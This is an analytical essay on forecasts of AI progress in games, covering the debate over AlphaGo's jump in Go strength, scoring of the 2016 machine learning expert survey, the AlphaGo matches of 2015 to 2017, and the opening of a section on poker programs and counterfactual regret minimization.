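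Even the 5.3 ranks are uncertain, because the two scales place Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, very differently. On Wedd's scale he was about 6⅔ dan, only a stone or so stronger than Zen had been in 2012. Anyone using that scale would have expected a program to beat him by about 2013 and would have called AlphaGo's win late. Silver and colleagues rated him at 2908, more than four ranks above Crazy Stone. Their figure is probably more accurate, since in 2015 a 1-dan professional could still give Zen a four-stone handicap and win. But Fan Hui played none of the other programs in the tournament, so only AlphaGo's results link his rating to theirs. A disagreement of three stones equals three years of progress at Grace's pace and six at the slower one.

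### Hardware, people and data

Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was a large advance over earlier programs. But he argued that any estimate of how much the methods had improved must account for DeepMind's data and its much larger team and computing power.

For hardware, Brundage pointed to the largest version of AlphaGo, which ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that run neural networks quickly. DeepMind used that version only to test the effect of more hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, and with parts of the program switched off. The ratings from these tests can be used to split the gap into steps.

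| Program | Elo | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 32 processors | 1929 | |
| AlphaGo on one machine, with only the network that suggests moves | 2416 | 487 |
| The same, plus the network that judges positions | 2890 | 474 |
| The same, on the cluster used against Fan Hui | 3140 | 250 |

The cluster accounts for about a fifth of the gap, or roughly one rank. AlphaGo on a single machine was four ranks ahead of Crazy Stone. To test this directly, DeepMind had the single-machine version give Crazy Stone four handicap stones, and it still won 77% of the games. With both networks switched off, the same machine was rated only 1457, well below Crazy Stone. The split is rough, since adding the parts in another order would give each a different share, but it does not make the cluster the main cause of the gap.

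Brundage also suggested running Crazy Stone on a comparable cluster. Nobody did, but we can guess the result from Grace's figures. In the experiments that Grace collected, doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less with each further doubling. Going from 32 processors to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, so even if each had added the full 100 points, Crazy Stone would have reached about 2450, still three ranks behind AlphaGo. This leaves out the GPUs, but DeepMind ran each rival on the best hardware the program supported, which for Crazy Stone included no GPUs.

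Brundage had a stronger point about how much the methods depended on hardware. With one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2890 to 2181, only about one rank above Crazy Stone. The same methods would probably not have beaten a professional on 2005 hardware. Cheap GPUs made the advance possible, and AlphaGo's team was the first to use them well.

Brundage's argument about data is weaker. AlphaGo's move network learned from 29.4 million positions in the games of strong KGS players, and he thought this collection might explain part of AlphaGo's strength, though he had not checked what other programs had used. Other groups were also training networks on human games. Their best published network predicted the expert's move 44.4% of the time, against 57.0% for DeepMind's, so access to game records cannot explain the whole difference.

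Neural networks were also already improving other Go programs. Facebook's Darkforest, the work of one or two people, had climbed two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan on KGS, and the experimental version of Zen that briefly held 7 dan used neural networks too. Müller's talk had listed combining such networks with tree search among the field's open problems. He said the networks alone played "much nicer looking" Go than his program Fuego but made a few blunders per game. He cited two papers on these networks, one of them by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who all worked on AlphaGo.

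A careful observer in late 2015 could therefore have expected the first step in the table, worth about two ranks. The second was harder to foresee because no rival had a network that judged positions well enough to be useful in a search. Silver and colleagues needed 30 million games of self-play to train theirs. Darkforest's climb ended one rank below the level that older programs had reached in 2012, so it is also less impressive than it sounds.

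Yudkowsky and Brundage were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that the strength of the best program jumped, and that this was a jump even if the ingredients were known beforehand. Forecasting when a machine will beat the champion requires the unadjusted record, in which AlphaGo is a break of roughly five to ten years. Brundage was right that the old trend described small teams. It could not be used to predict what would happen when a large company took up the problem, and a good forecast would have allowed for that possibility. But his adjustments only shrink the break. After a generous allowance for hardware, three ranks remain, which is still three years of progress at the faster pace, though some of that is due to the size of the team.

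### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The best public record of Go programs' ratings comes from CGOS, a server where the programs play one another. According to Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020), the top rating on the full board rose slowly until 2012 and had made a "big jump" by 2016. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so its ratings cannot show whether the jump began before AlphaGo. There was no such jump on the small 9 × 9 board.

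In March 2016, Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap. In June it beat a 6-dan professional with two stones, which no program on general sale had done before, according to Uberdude in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. Later that year it won one of three games against Cho Chikun with no handicap, using 44 processor cores and four GPUs. The handicap had gone from four stones to nearly none within a year, on hardware that a small company could afford. This is further evidence that the methods mattered more than the cluster. It is poor evidence of what would have happened without AlphaGo, because by then Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper.

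A fair test would run AlphaGo and the rival programs of late 2015 on identical machines. Brundage thought Darkforest was the best candidate, but its developers had taken it offline after AlphaGo's win. DeepMind's internal records would be more useful. They could show how many designs the company tried before it found the one that worked, and how good the second best was, which are questions raised on Issawiki. If AlphaGo's strength rose gradually over many versions, the public record shows a break largely because DeepMind worked in private and published once. A sudden rise between two versions on the same hardware would support Yudkowsky's view that a single improvement in method can equal years of ordinary progress.

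## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, scored ten years on

In early 2016 Miles Brundage complained that nobody had rigorously asked experts about the future of computer Go. A team led by Katja Grace surveyed machine learning researchers from 3 May to 28 June that year, starting seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey came too late to show what the field had expected of AlphaGo, but respondents gave both dates and probabilities for several other games, which almost none of the earlier forecasters had done. The period covered by their ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026.

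### Respondents and questions

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. Most worked in universities. On average, they had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to take part.

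The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Each of the 352 respondents saw four of them, chosen at random, so each forecast comes from a much smaller group. For StarCraft, 24 people answered, and between 33 and 44 answered each of the other game questions.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if at least one of the richest labs could manage it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents were asked to ignore whether any lab would try.

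This definition makes the forecasts hard to score. A public success proves that a task was feasible, but the absence of one may only mean that no lab tried. A success can also come up to a year after the task became feasible, because a task counts as feasible in mid-2026 if a lab starting then could finish by mid-2027.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the questions and the median answers.

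| Game | Task | Median years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% |
| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2, 4, 6 | 90% |
| StarCraft II | "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", given only "a video of the screen" | 2, 5, 10 | 70% |
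| Atari, quick learning | Beat human novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2, 5, 10 | 40% |
| Go, few games | "Defeat the best Go players", after "training only on as many games" as those players have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% |
| Atari, all games | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 5, 10, 15 | 50% |
| Random game | Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice, after less than ten minutes of play | 5, 10, 15 | 25% |

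In Angry Birds, players use a slingshot to knock down towers of blocks. The Atari games come from an early home console. Dota 2 and Diplomacy were not on the list.

Several of the tasks require more than winning. In the Go task, the program may train on only as many games as the best human players have played. According to a note to the question, AlphaGo had played an estimated hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life, so the program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. The StarCraft task similarly excludes programs that receive information directly from the game's software.

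### The two ways of asking gave different answers

Respondents who named the number of years for a given probability put a 50% chance on the Go task within 8.5 years. Those who named the probability for a given number of years gave it only 10% within ten. For StarCraft, the first group gave a 90% chance within ten years and the second gave 70%. The first group expected earlier success on six of the seven game tasks, and the groups agreed on the other, the full set of Atari games.

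The groups were made up of different people, with a dozen or so in each StarCraft group, so part of the StarCraft gap may be chance. But the pattern held across most of the survey. Grace (2017) counted 28 of the 32 tasks as more likely than not within ten years when respondents named years, and 16 when they named probabilities. Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, later compared ten of the tasks and found that naming probabilities led to later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

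The effect of wording was much larger on the survey's most ambitious questions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every occupation 122 years away, although these are nearly the same event. If respondents had settled estimates, their answers would not differ so much between the two wordings. Many probably made up a number on the spot, and nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

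### Why the published figures differ from the medians

The 2017 paper gives 3.6 years for poker (the median in the table is 3), 3 for Angry Birds (4), 6 for StarCraft (5), 8.8 for all Atari games (10) and 17.6 for the Go task (8.5). Both sets of figures correctly summarize the same survey.

Each median is the middle answer among the people who named years. For the paper, Grace and colleagues used everyone's answers. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to get that person's probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

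Averaging gives more weight to people who expect a long wait. Suppose that three people think a task has an 80%, a 50% and a 2% chance of being feasible within five years. The median person reaches 50% at five years, but the average is only

(80 + 50 + 2) ÷ 3 = 44%

so the average curve reaches 50% later. The StarCraft answers look like this. According to the supplement to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a follow-up survey, the dozen people who named years put the 50% point anywhere from 2 to 60 years away, with a median of 5 and a mean of 10.8. For the Go task, the difference comes mostly from including the second group, who thought success within ten years very unlikely.

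In the main text of that paper, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers with a third method, taking the median across respondents of each of a gamma curve's two parameters. This put the 50% date for all Atari games in late 2033, compared with 2026 using the plain median and early 2025 as implied by the 2017 paper's figure. These dates span more than eight years but come from the same set of answers, so a statement such as "experts expected Atari by 2026" needs to specify the method.

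### Scoring the ten-year answers

The answers to the "within ten years" questions can be scored without fitting curves. In the Brier scores below, the outcome is 1 if the task was feasible by mid-2026 and 0 if not.

| Task | Forecast | Score if feasible | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| StarCraft II | 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Angry Birds | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
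| Atari, all games | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Random game | 25% | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Go, few games | 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

Poker is the clearest success, because the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player tables in 2019. World Series tables are larger and include weak players, whom a professional may exploit better than a program that never adapts to its opponents. But playing "well enough to win" the World Series cannot mean being sure of winning, because nobody wins a big tournament without luck. Zhang and colleagues counted the task as achieved, as did Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay on AI forecasting for which three judges went through the list.

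The judges disagree about Atari. In March 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the set researchers normally use, and Zhang and colleagues counted this as meeting the task. Alexander and Levermore both marked the task as unmet. There are hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so a lab that could manage these could probably manage the rest. The disagreement doesn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way.

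In 2023 Alexander and Levermore also marked the other four tasks as unmet. If those verdicts still hold and only poker and Atari count, the average is

(0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.01) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.29

which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Angry Birds alone contributes nearly half of the total. More generous verdicts change the result a great deal.

| Tasks counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Average score |
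|---|---|
| Poker and Atari | 0.29 |
| Poker, Atari and StarCraft | 0.22 |
| Poker, Atari, StarCraft and Angry Birds | 0.09 |
| All six | 0.30 |

The third row seems closer to what the respondents meant by feasible than the first. No large lab had made a serious attempt at Angry Birds by 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it is hard to believe the best-resourced lab could not master the game within a year. The case for StarCraft is similar. But the same reasoning applies to Go. Labs had little reason to restrict a Go program to 50,000 games, so the lack of a public result is weak evidence that none of them could have succeeded. If the Go task was feasible too, the average rises back to 0.22, and if the random game was also feasible, it rises to 0.30.

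The StarCraft forecast is also uncertain. AI Impacts reports a median of 70%, whereas the supplement to *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 55%, based on 12 people. In a group that small, adding or removing one answer can move the median that far. Using 55% improves the first row's score from 0.29 to 0.25 and slightly worsens the second's, from 0.22 to 0.24. Adding the quick-learning Atari task, which had a forecast of 40% and scores 0.16 or 0.36, would not change the results much.

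The respondents' six probabilities add up to 3.15, so the forecasts implied about three feasible tasks. That is more than the strict count of two, but fewer than the four counted if StarCraft and Angry Birds are included.

### Levermore's scoring and the argument over StarCraft

In February 2023, Levermore had scored all 32 tasks in the other half of the survey, in which people named years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, and he subtracted one because the definition gives a lab a year to do the work. He took the highest probability the median respondents had reached within five and a half years. If they had given 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he counted this as 10%, which makes the forecasts look more cautious than they were.

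By his count, 10 tasks had been achieved, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts, and the Brier score was 0.21. He also rescored the forecasts with every waiting time 1.5 times as long, which gave 0.26, and with every waiting time shortened by the same factor, which gave 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gave 0.31. The respondents therefore had roughly the right overall pace and some idea of which tasks were easier, though 0.21 is only a modest improvement on 0.25.

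Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games. He marked only one of the seven game-playing tasks, poker, as achieved, although respondents had put the 50% dates for Angry Birds, StarCraft and quick learning on Atari within the period. The conclusion about games depends partly on his verdict on Agent57. If Agent57 counts, one task was achieved much sooner than forecast, since respondents had given that task only a 10% chance by then. The average score for the seven tasks under his method would also rise from 0.11 to 0.23.

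Levermore had originally marked StarCraft as achieved as well. Alexander objected that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players in 2019 but not the champions, and knew of no progress since. Levermore agreed that "the best human players" should mean the very best and changed his verdict. Another reader thought either answer was reasonable. AlphaStar had played under a speed limit, and a program without one could probably beat anybody. The question also required a program to work from pictures of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do, but a lab could probably have trained a second program to extract the information it needed from them.

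Alexander and the other reader interpreted the question differently. Alexander was asking what a program had done, and the other reader was asking what a lab could do within a year. The survey's definition favours the second reading, but it leaves the answer to guesswork. It is also unclear whether respondents imagined a program limited to human speed. Removing that limit makes the task easier, and some respondents may not have thought such a win would count.

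Levermore's overall score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed two verdicts, one on StarCraft and one on whether AI could explain its moves in a game to a layman. The rise came from the second, which Alexander had persuaded him to change. Levermore had the forecast for that at 10%, so changing the outcome from no to yes raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 (0.8 ÷ 32) to the overall score. The StarCraft change had no effect because his method gave it a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

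### The same questions in 2019, 2022 and 2023

Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about some of the tasks in late 2019. They asked when each would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to judge than feasibility. They left out poker because Pluribus had already achieved it. The new respondents' 50% date for all Atari games was 2024, nine years earlier than the date the same method produced from the 2016 answers. Agent57 appeared about five months after most of them had replied, so their forecast was closer than the 2016 one but still about four years too late. The respondents also expected AI to win at Angry Birds by late 2022, but it had not done so by June 2023.

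Grace repeated the full survey in summer 2022, with about 740 respondents. The 2022 dates below come from Alexander, and the 2016 dates are the medians counted from 2016.

| Task | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2022 survey | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 8 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |
| Atari, quick learning | 2021 | 2027 | 6 |
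| Go, few games | Late 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| Atari, all games | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| Random game | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates for the game tasks moved later by a median of six years, so the typical game task seemed as far away in 2022 as it had in 2016. Alexander found a median change of three years over all 32 tasks, so the predictions slipped more for games than for the other tasks.

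Poker is the strangest case. Three years after Pluribus, the median respondent thought it would take AI another five years. Grace had kept tasks that AI had already achieved so that the surveys would match. Some respondents may have assumed that nothing on the list had been achieved yet, and so thought they had misunderstood any task that AI seemed able to do. Alexander tested this explanation on five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed. Respondents had given these tasks between four and ten years, even though AI really had not achieved them yet.

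Alexander suspects that people choose a number based on how hard a task sounds, whatever the year. They give an easy-sounding task about three years and a medium one five to ten. Go programmers and players had used "ten years" in much the same way before AlphaGo. If this is right, the accurate poker forecast of 2016 was partly luck, since a similar answer six years later was badly wrong. The 2016 respondents who named years deserve some credit, because their medians put poker ahead of every other game task and it was the first to produce a widely accepted success. Those who named probabilities thought success at Angry Birds was more likely, at 90% against 70% for poker.

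The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. Compared with 2022, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average forecast moved one year earlier. None of the game tasks was among the six that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The larger sample did not remove the framing effect. Respondents who named years gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years.

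### Whether researchers were still too slow about games

Coulom, Levy and several Go players had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to come years later than it did. The 2016 respondents erred in both directions. Their median date for poker was almost exactly right, and their date for all Atari games was about six years too late if Agent57 counts as meeting the milestone. Their date for Angry Birds was at least three years too early, judged by public results up to June 2023, and their date for quick learning on Atari was at least two years too early. Their StarCraft date was a year and a half too late if AlphaStar's 2019 result is good enough, and at least two years too early if it isn't.

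A statistical test by Zhang and colleagues points the same way. By their method, the 2016 answers implied that labs would achieve about four of the tasks in the analysis by the start of 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. The researchers counted two that had been achieved, poker and Atari. The shortfall is too small to show that the respondents were too optimistic, but it doesn't support the idea that they underestimated the pace of progress.

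One possible explanation is that AlphaGo had made the respondents less cautious about games, since they answered within months of its match against Lee Sedol. This can't be checked because nobody had asked them the same questions a year earlier.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Most of the individual Go forecasts were about a program winning by any means, and DeepMind could use as many practice games and processors as it liked. Grace's team wrote several of the 2016 questions to remove such advantages by limiting the number of games, the minutes of practice or the information a program could use. A lab that only wants to beat a champion has no reason to accept those limits. The respondents may have judged the pace of research quite well and still given dates that were too early, because few labs were working on the tasks as the survey defined them.

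## The AlphaGo matches of 2015 to 2017

Unlike the survey's Go task, AlphaGo's matches had no limit on practice games. The program played on the full board under standard rules, with no handicap.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy then improved through about 1.3 million games of self-play, in which training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues report that, without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program ranked 2 dan on KGS.

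The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on human games, which it mostly memorized. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network could recognize the game instead of evaluating the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

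The search explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + 5 × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. Suppose *T* is 100. Move A has a *Q* of 0.10, a *P* of 0.4 and 80 tries, while move B has a *Q* of 0.05, a *P* of 0.1 and four tries.

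A: 0.10 + 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.35

B: 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 1.05

The search tries B next. A has done better so far, but the search has hardly looked at B.

When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two estimates of it, one from the value network and one from playing the game out quickly with a much cruder move-picker. It then updates *Q* for every move along the line and starts again. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

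The policy network that guided this search was trained only on human games. It worked better there than the stronger, self-play version, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while the self-play version concentrated on a single best one. Self-play mattered mainly because it produced the games that the value network learned from. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that Deep Blue's programmers had instead built their chess evaluation from more than 8,000 factors.

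### The conditions of the three matches

All three matches used Chinese rules and gave White 7.5 points for moving second. A player who runs out of main thinking time gets a few short overtime periods, and loses a period only by spending longer than its full length on a single move.

| | Fan Hui | Lee Sedol | Ke Jie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5–9 October 2015 | 9–15 March 2016 | 23–27 May 2017 |
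| Place | London | Seoul | Wuzhen, China |
| AlphaGo's score | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–0 |
| Main time per player | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Overtime periods | Three of 30 seconds | Three of 60 seconds | Five of 60 seconds |
| Hardware | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

### What the games against Fan Hui showed

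Fan Hui chose the time limits and playing conditions. He played ten games over the five days, one formal and one informal each day. In the informal games, the players had only the 30-second periods. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won all five formal games but lost two of the five informal ones.

The referee, Toby Manning, wrote in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that Fan thought he would do better with more time. But both of Fan's wins came in the five informal games, which were faster than the five formal ones. This may be chance, since two losses in ten games would both fall among the informal ones 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9) if AlphaGo was equally likely to lose at either speed.

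The score over all ten games, 8–2, is therefore a better guide to AlphaGo's strength than 5–0. Winning 80% of games corresponds to a modest lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur rank on KGS, over a player ranked between 600th and 700th in the world.

The games also contained obvious errors. In the third formal game, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return, and Manning called one of its moves there "particularly crass". Fan should have won from that position, but he attacked too ambitiously a few moves later. He said afterwards he had become stressed and lost confidence during the match.

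### Predictions for the match against Lee Sedol

DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with its plan to play Lee Sedol in March. Lee had won 18 international titles, though by then he ranked fourth in the world. That day *Nature* published reactions from people in Go and AI, which appear in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had mastered checkers, said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and recalled that Deep Blue had taken eight years to go from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. But he thought AlphaGo might beat the top players "within a year or two".

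Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She was more doubtful in Manning's report. After looking through the game records, she questioned whether AlphaGo was strong enough for the world's top professionals, though she wondered if it might play better against a stronger opponent. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, gave no odds but said the team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

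On 22 February, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee of the Associated Press reported his reasons in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). He thought the program had been slightly weaker than him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve, though he said a match in a year or two would be hard to predict. The first translation had him calling AlphaGo "a few levels lower", which the corrected story changed to "slightly lower". The correction makes his forecast look bolder, because to expect a 4–1 win he would need about an 80% chance in each game, which means being as far above AlphaGo as AlphaGo was above Fan.

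Two French researchers, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, were more careful in *Human vs Machine*, which CNRS News published just before the Lee match. They wrote that Fan was far from world class and had led for much of his match against AlphaGo, and that Lee would have comfortably beaten the version Fan played in October. DeepMind's engineers accepted that this version would have lost to Lee, but said the current one was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that only DeepMind could test the current version's strength, so its optimism might be justified.

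Lee was less confident by the eve of the match. He told reporters that AlphaGo seemed to work "far more efficiently" than he had thought, and said "I may not beat AlphaGo by such a large margin". The same AFP report, *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), quotes Fan as saying that Lee would face "a machine that is much stronger than the one that played against me", though Fan had to keep his expectations for the match secret.

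### Why Lee's prediction was wrong

AlphaGo had won the first three games by 12 March, which decided the match. Schaeffer had estimated less than seven weeks earlier that it would need a year or two, and Lee had given the same estimate less than three weeks before the win.

Lee's error was too large to explain by bad luck. If he really had an 80% chance in each game, AlphaGo would have won four or more of the five less than 1% of the time. He had judged the October games correctly, since DeepMind's own engineers agreed that he would have beaten that version, but he wrongly expected much the same opponent five months later.

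DeepMind had made several changes in that time, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The October value network had learned from games the policy network played without searching, while the new one learned from fast games by the complete program, which played much better. DeepMind repeated this step several times, so that a better value network produced better games for training the next one. Both networks were also larger and had trained for longer, and the TPUs ran them faster. When the researchers later rated the versions against each other, the one that played Lee scored 3,739 Elo and the one that played Fan scored 3,144. The 595-point gap implies that the newer version would win about 97% of games between them.

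Lee could not have known these details, but the paper of January 2016 contained a strong hint that AlphaGo could improve quickly. Training the policy network on human games had taken about three weeks, improving it through self-play one day, and training the value network one week. Even allowing time to generate the self-play games, DeepMind could have repeated the process several times before March. Five months is a short time for a professional player to improve, and Go programs had hardly improved between 2012 and 2015, but neither fact was a good guide to a program that a large company could retrain in weeks.

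Some amateurs did think about the rate of improvement. In a forum thread with a poll on the match, one poster voted 4–1 for Lee but warned that five more months of training might close the gap. Uberdude, in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, took up a suggestion that AlphaGo had been around 3 dan in February 2015 and put it at perhaps European 8 dan by October. That is five ranks in eight months. At the same pace, another five months would add

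5 × 5/8 ≈ 3 ranks

Uberdude did not do this calculation and expected diminishing returns. But DeepMind later measured the gain from October to March at three handicap stones, or about three ranks. The calculation came close to this partly by luck, because both starting figures were guesses, but it was still a better approach than judging AlphaGo only by its October games. Another poster in the thread, pookpooi (2016), predicted 5–0 for AlphaGo.

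During the first game, while the outcome still seemed in doubt, Eliezer Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won the match with only three games, rather than four or five. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, explains that DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until the program seemed just good enough, so the program was unlikely to have made exactly enough progress for an even contest. He was right that the match would be lopsided, but his argument gave no basis for predicting the winner.

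### The game that Lee won

After two games, forecasters may have overcorrected for the early surprise. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 73 people gave a combined probability of 25% on the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* If Lee's chance was the same in each game, this implies about 9% per game, since 1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25. Lee won the fourth game, so the forecast has a poor Brier score of (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56.

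AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of that game. Then Lee played an unexpected 78th move, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and it resigned after move 180. Yudkowsky had written after the second game that Lee was probably far outclassed, and he admitted that AlphaGo's loss surprised him. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning it was stronger than any human in most positions but had flaws a person could exploit.

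The match score alone doesn't establish even that much. Between two equally strong players, a given one wins at least four games out of five 19% of the time (6/32). Lee may also have wasted some of his early chances. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, as saying that Lee had arguably played unlike himself in the first two games to look for weaknesses. Redmond said that Lee played his own game in the third and still lost.

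After the match, Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). He may have been right about the version he played, but DeepMind kept training AlphaGo, and its next opponents again faced a much stronger version.

### Ke Jie and the end of the contest

Around New Year 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. By the time it played Ke Jie that May, the result was hardly in doubt. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two.

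AlphaGo chooses moves to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin, so it will give up points to make a lead safer. Ke's half-point loss therefore does not mean that he nearly won. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen for the American Go Association, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close.

In a talk there, Silver said that Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, which was itself three stones stronger than the version that played Fan. But in Elo ratings the second gain was nearly twice the first, with Master's 4,858 being 1,119 points above the Lee version's rating. Both measures come from programs playing one another, and Silver warned that the stones might not convert directly into handicaps for humans. It is therefore hard to say how many stones Ke would have needed for an even game.

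Master was stronger than the version that played Lee because of better networks and training, not more hardware. Silver said that it used a tenth of the earlier version's computation. Okun's report mentions a single TPU, but the 2017 paper gives four, which is closer to a tenth of the earlier 48. Nobody outside DeepMind could measure these improvements until the next match.

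## Matches against poker professionals, 2015 to 2019

AlphaGo could give each position a single value because both players saw the whole board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes it with other cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. A poker program therefore has to work out how often to take each action with each possible hand. Since 2007, most of the strongest programs have done this with a method called counterfactual regret minimization.

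### Learning from regret

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus and Pluribus. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, they explain that Pluribus learns through self-play, choosing its actions at random at first. After each practice hand, it calculates what every other action would have earned, which it can do because it has access to every player's strategy. An action's regret is the amount it would have earned minus the average over the actions the program might have taken. The program adds up each action's regret across hands. Under the most common rule, regret matching, it then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret and ignores any action whose total is negative.

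Suppose a program has put four chips into the pot and can fold, call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The results below are invented.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Result in chips (average +1) | −4 | +2 | +5 |
| Regret | −5 | +1 | +4 |
| Round 2: probability | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Result in chips (average −1) | −4 | +3 | −2 |
| Regret | −3 | +4 | −1 |
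| Total regret | −8 | +5 | +3 |
| Round 3: probability | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Raising did well in the first round, so the program raised most of the time in the second. By then its opponent, which was also learning, had stopped folding to raises, and the program moved back towards calling. The probabilities can keep swinging for a long time, but in a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. The full algorithm repeats this calculation at every decision point in the game.

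No-limit hold'em has far too many decision points to solve in full, so programs solve a simplified version that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes.

### The results and how the organizers reduced luck

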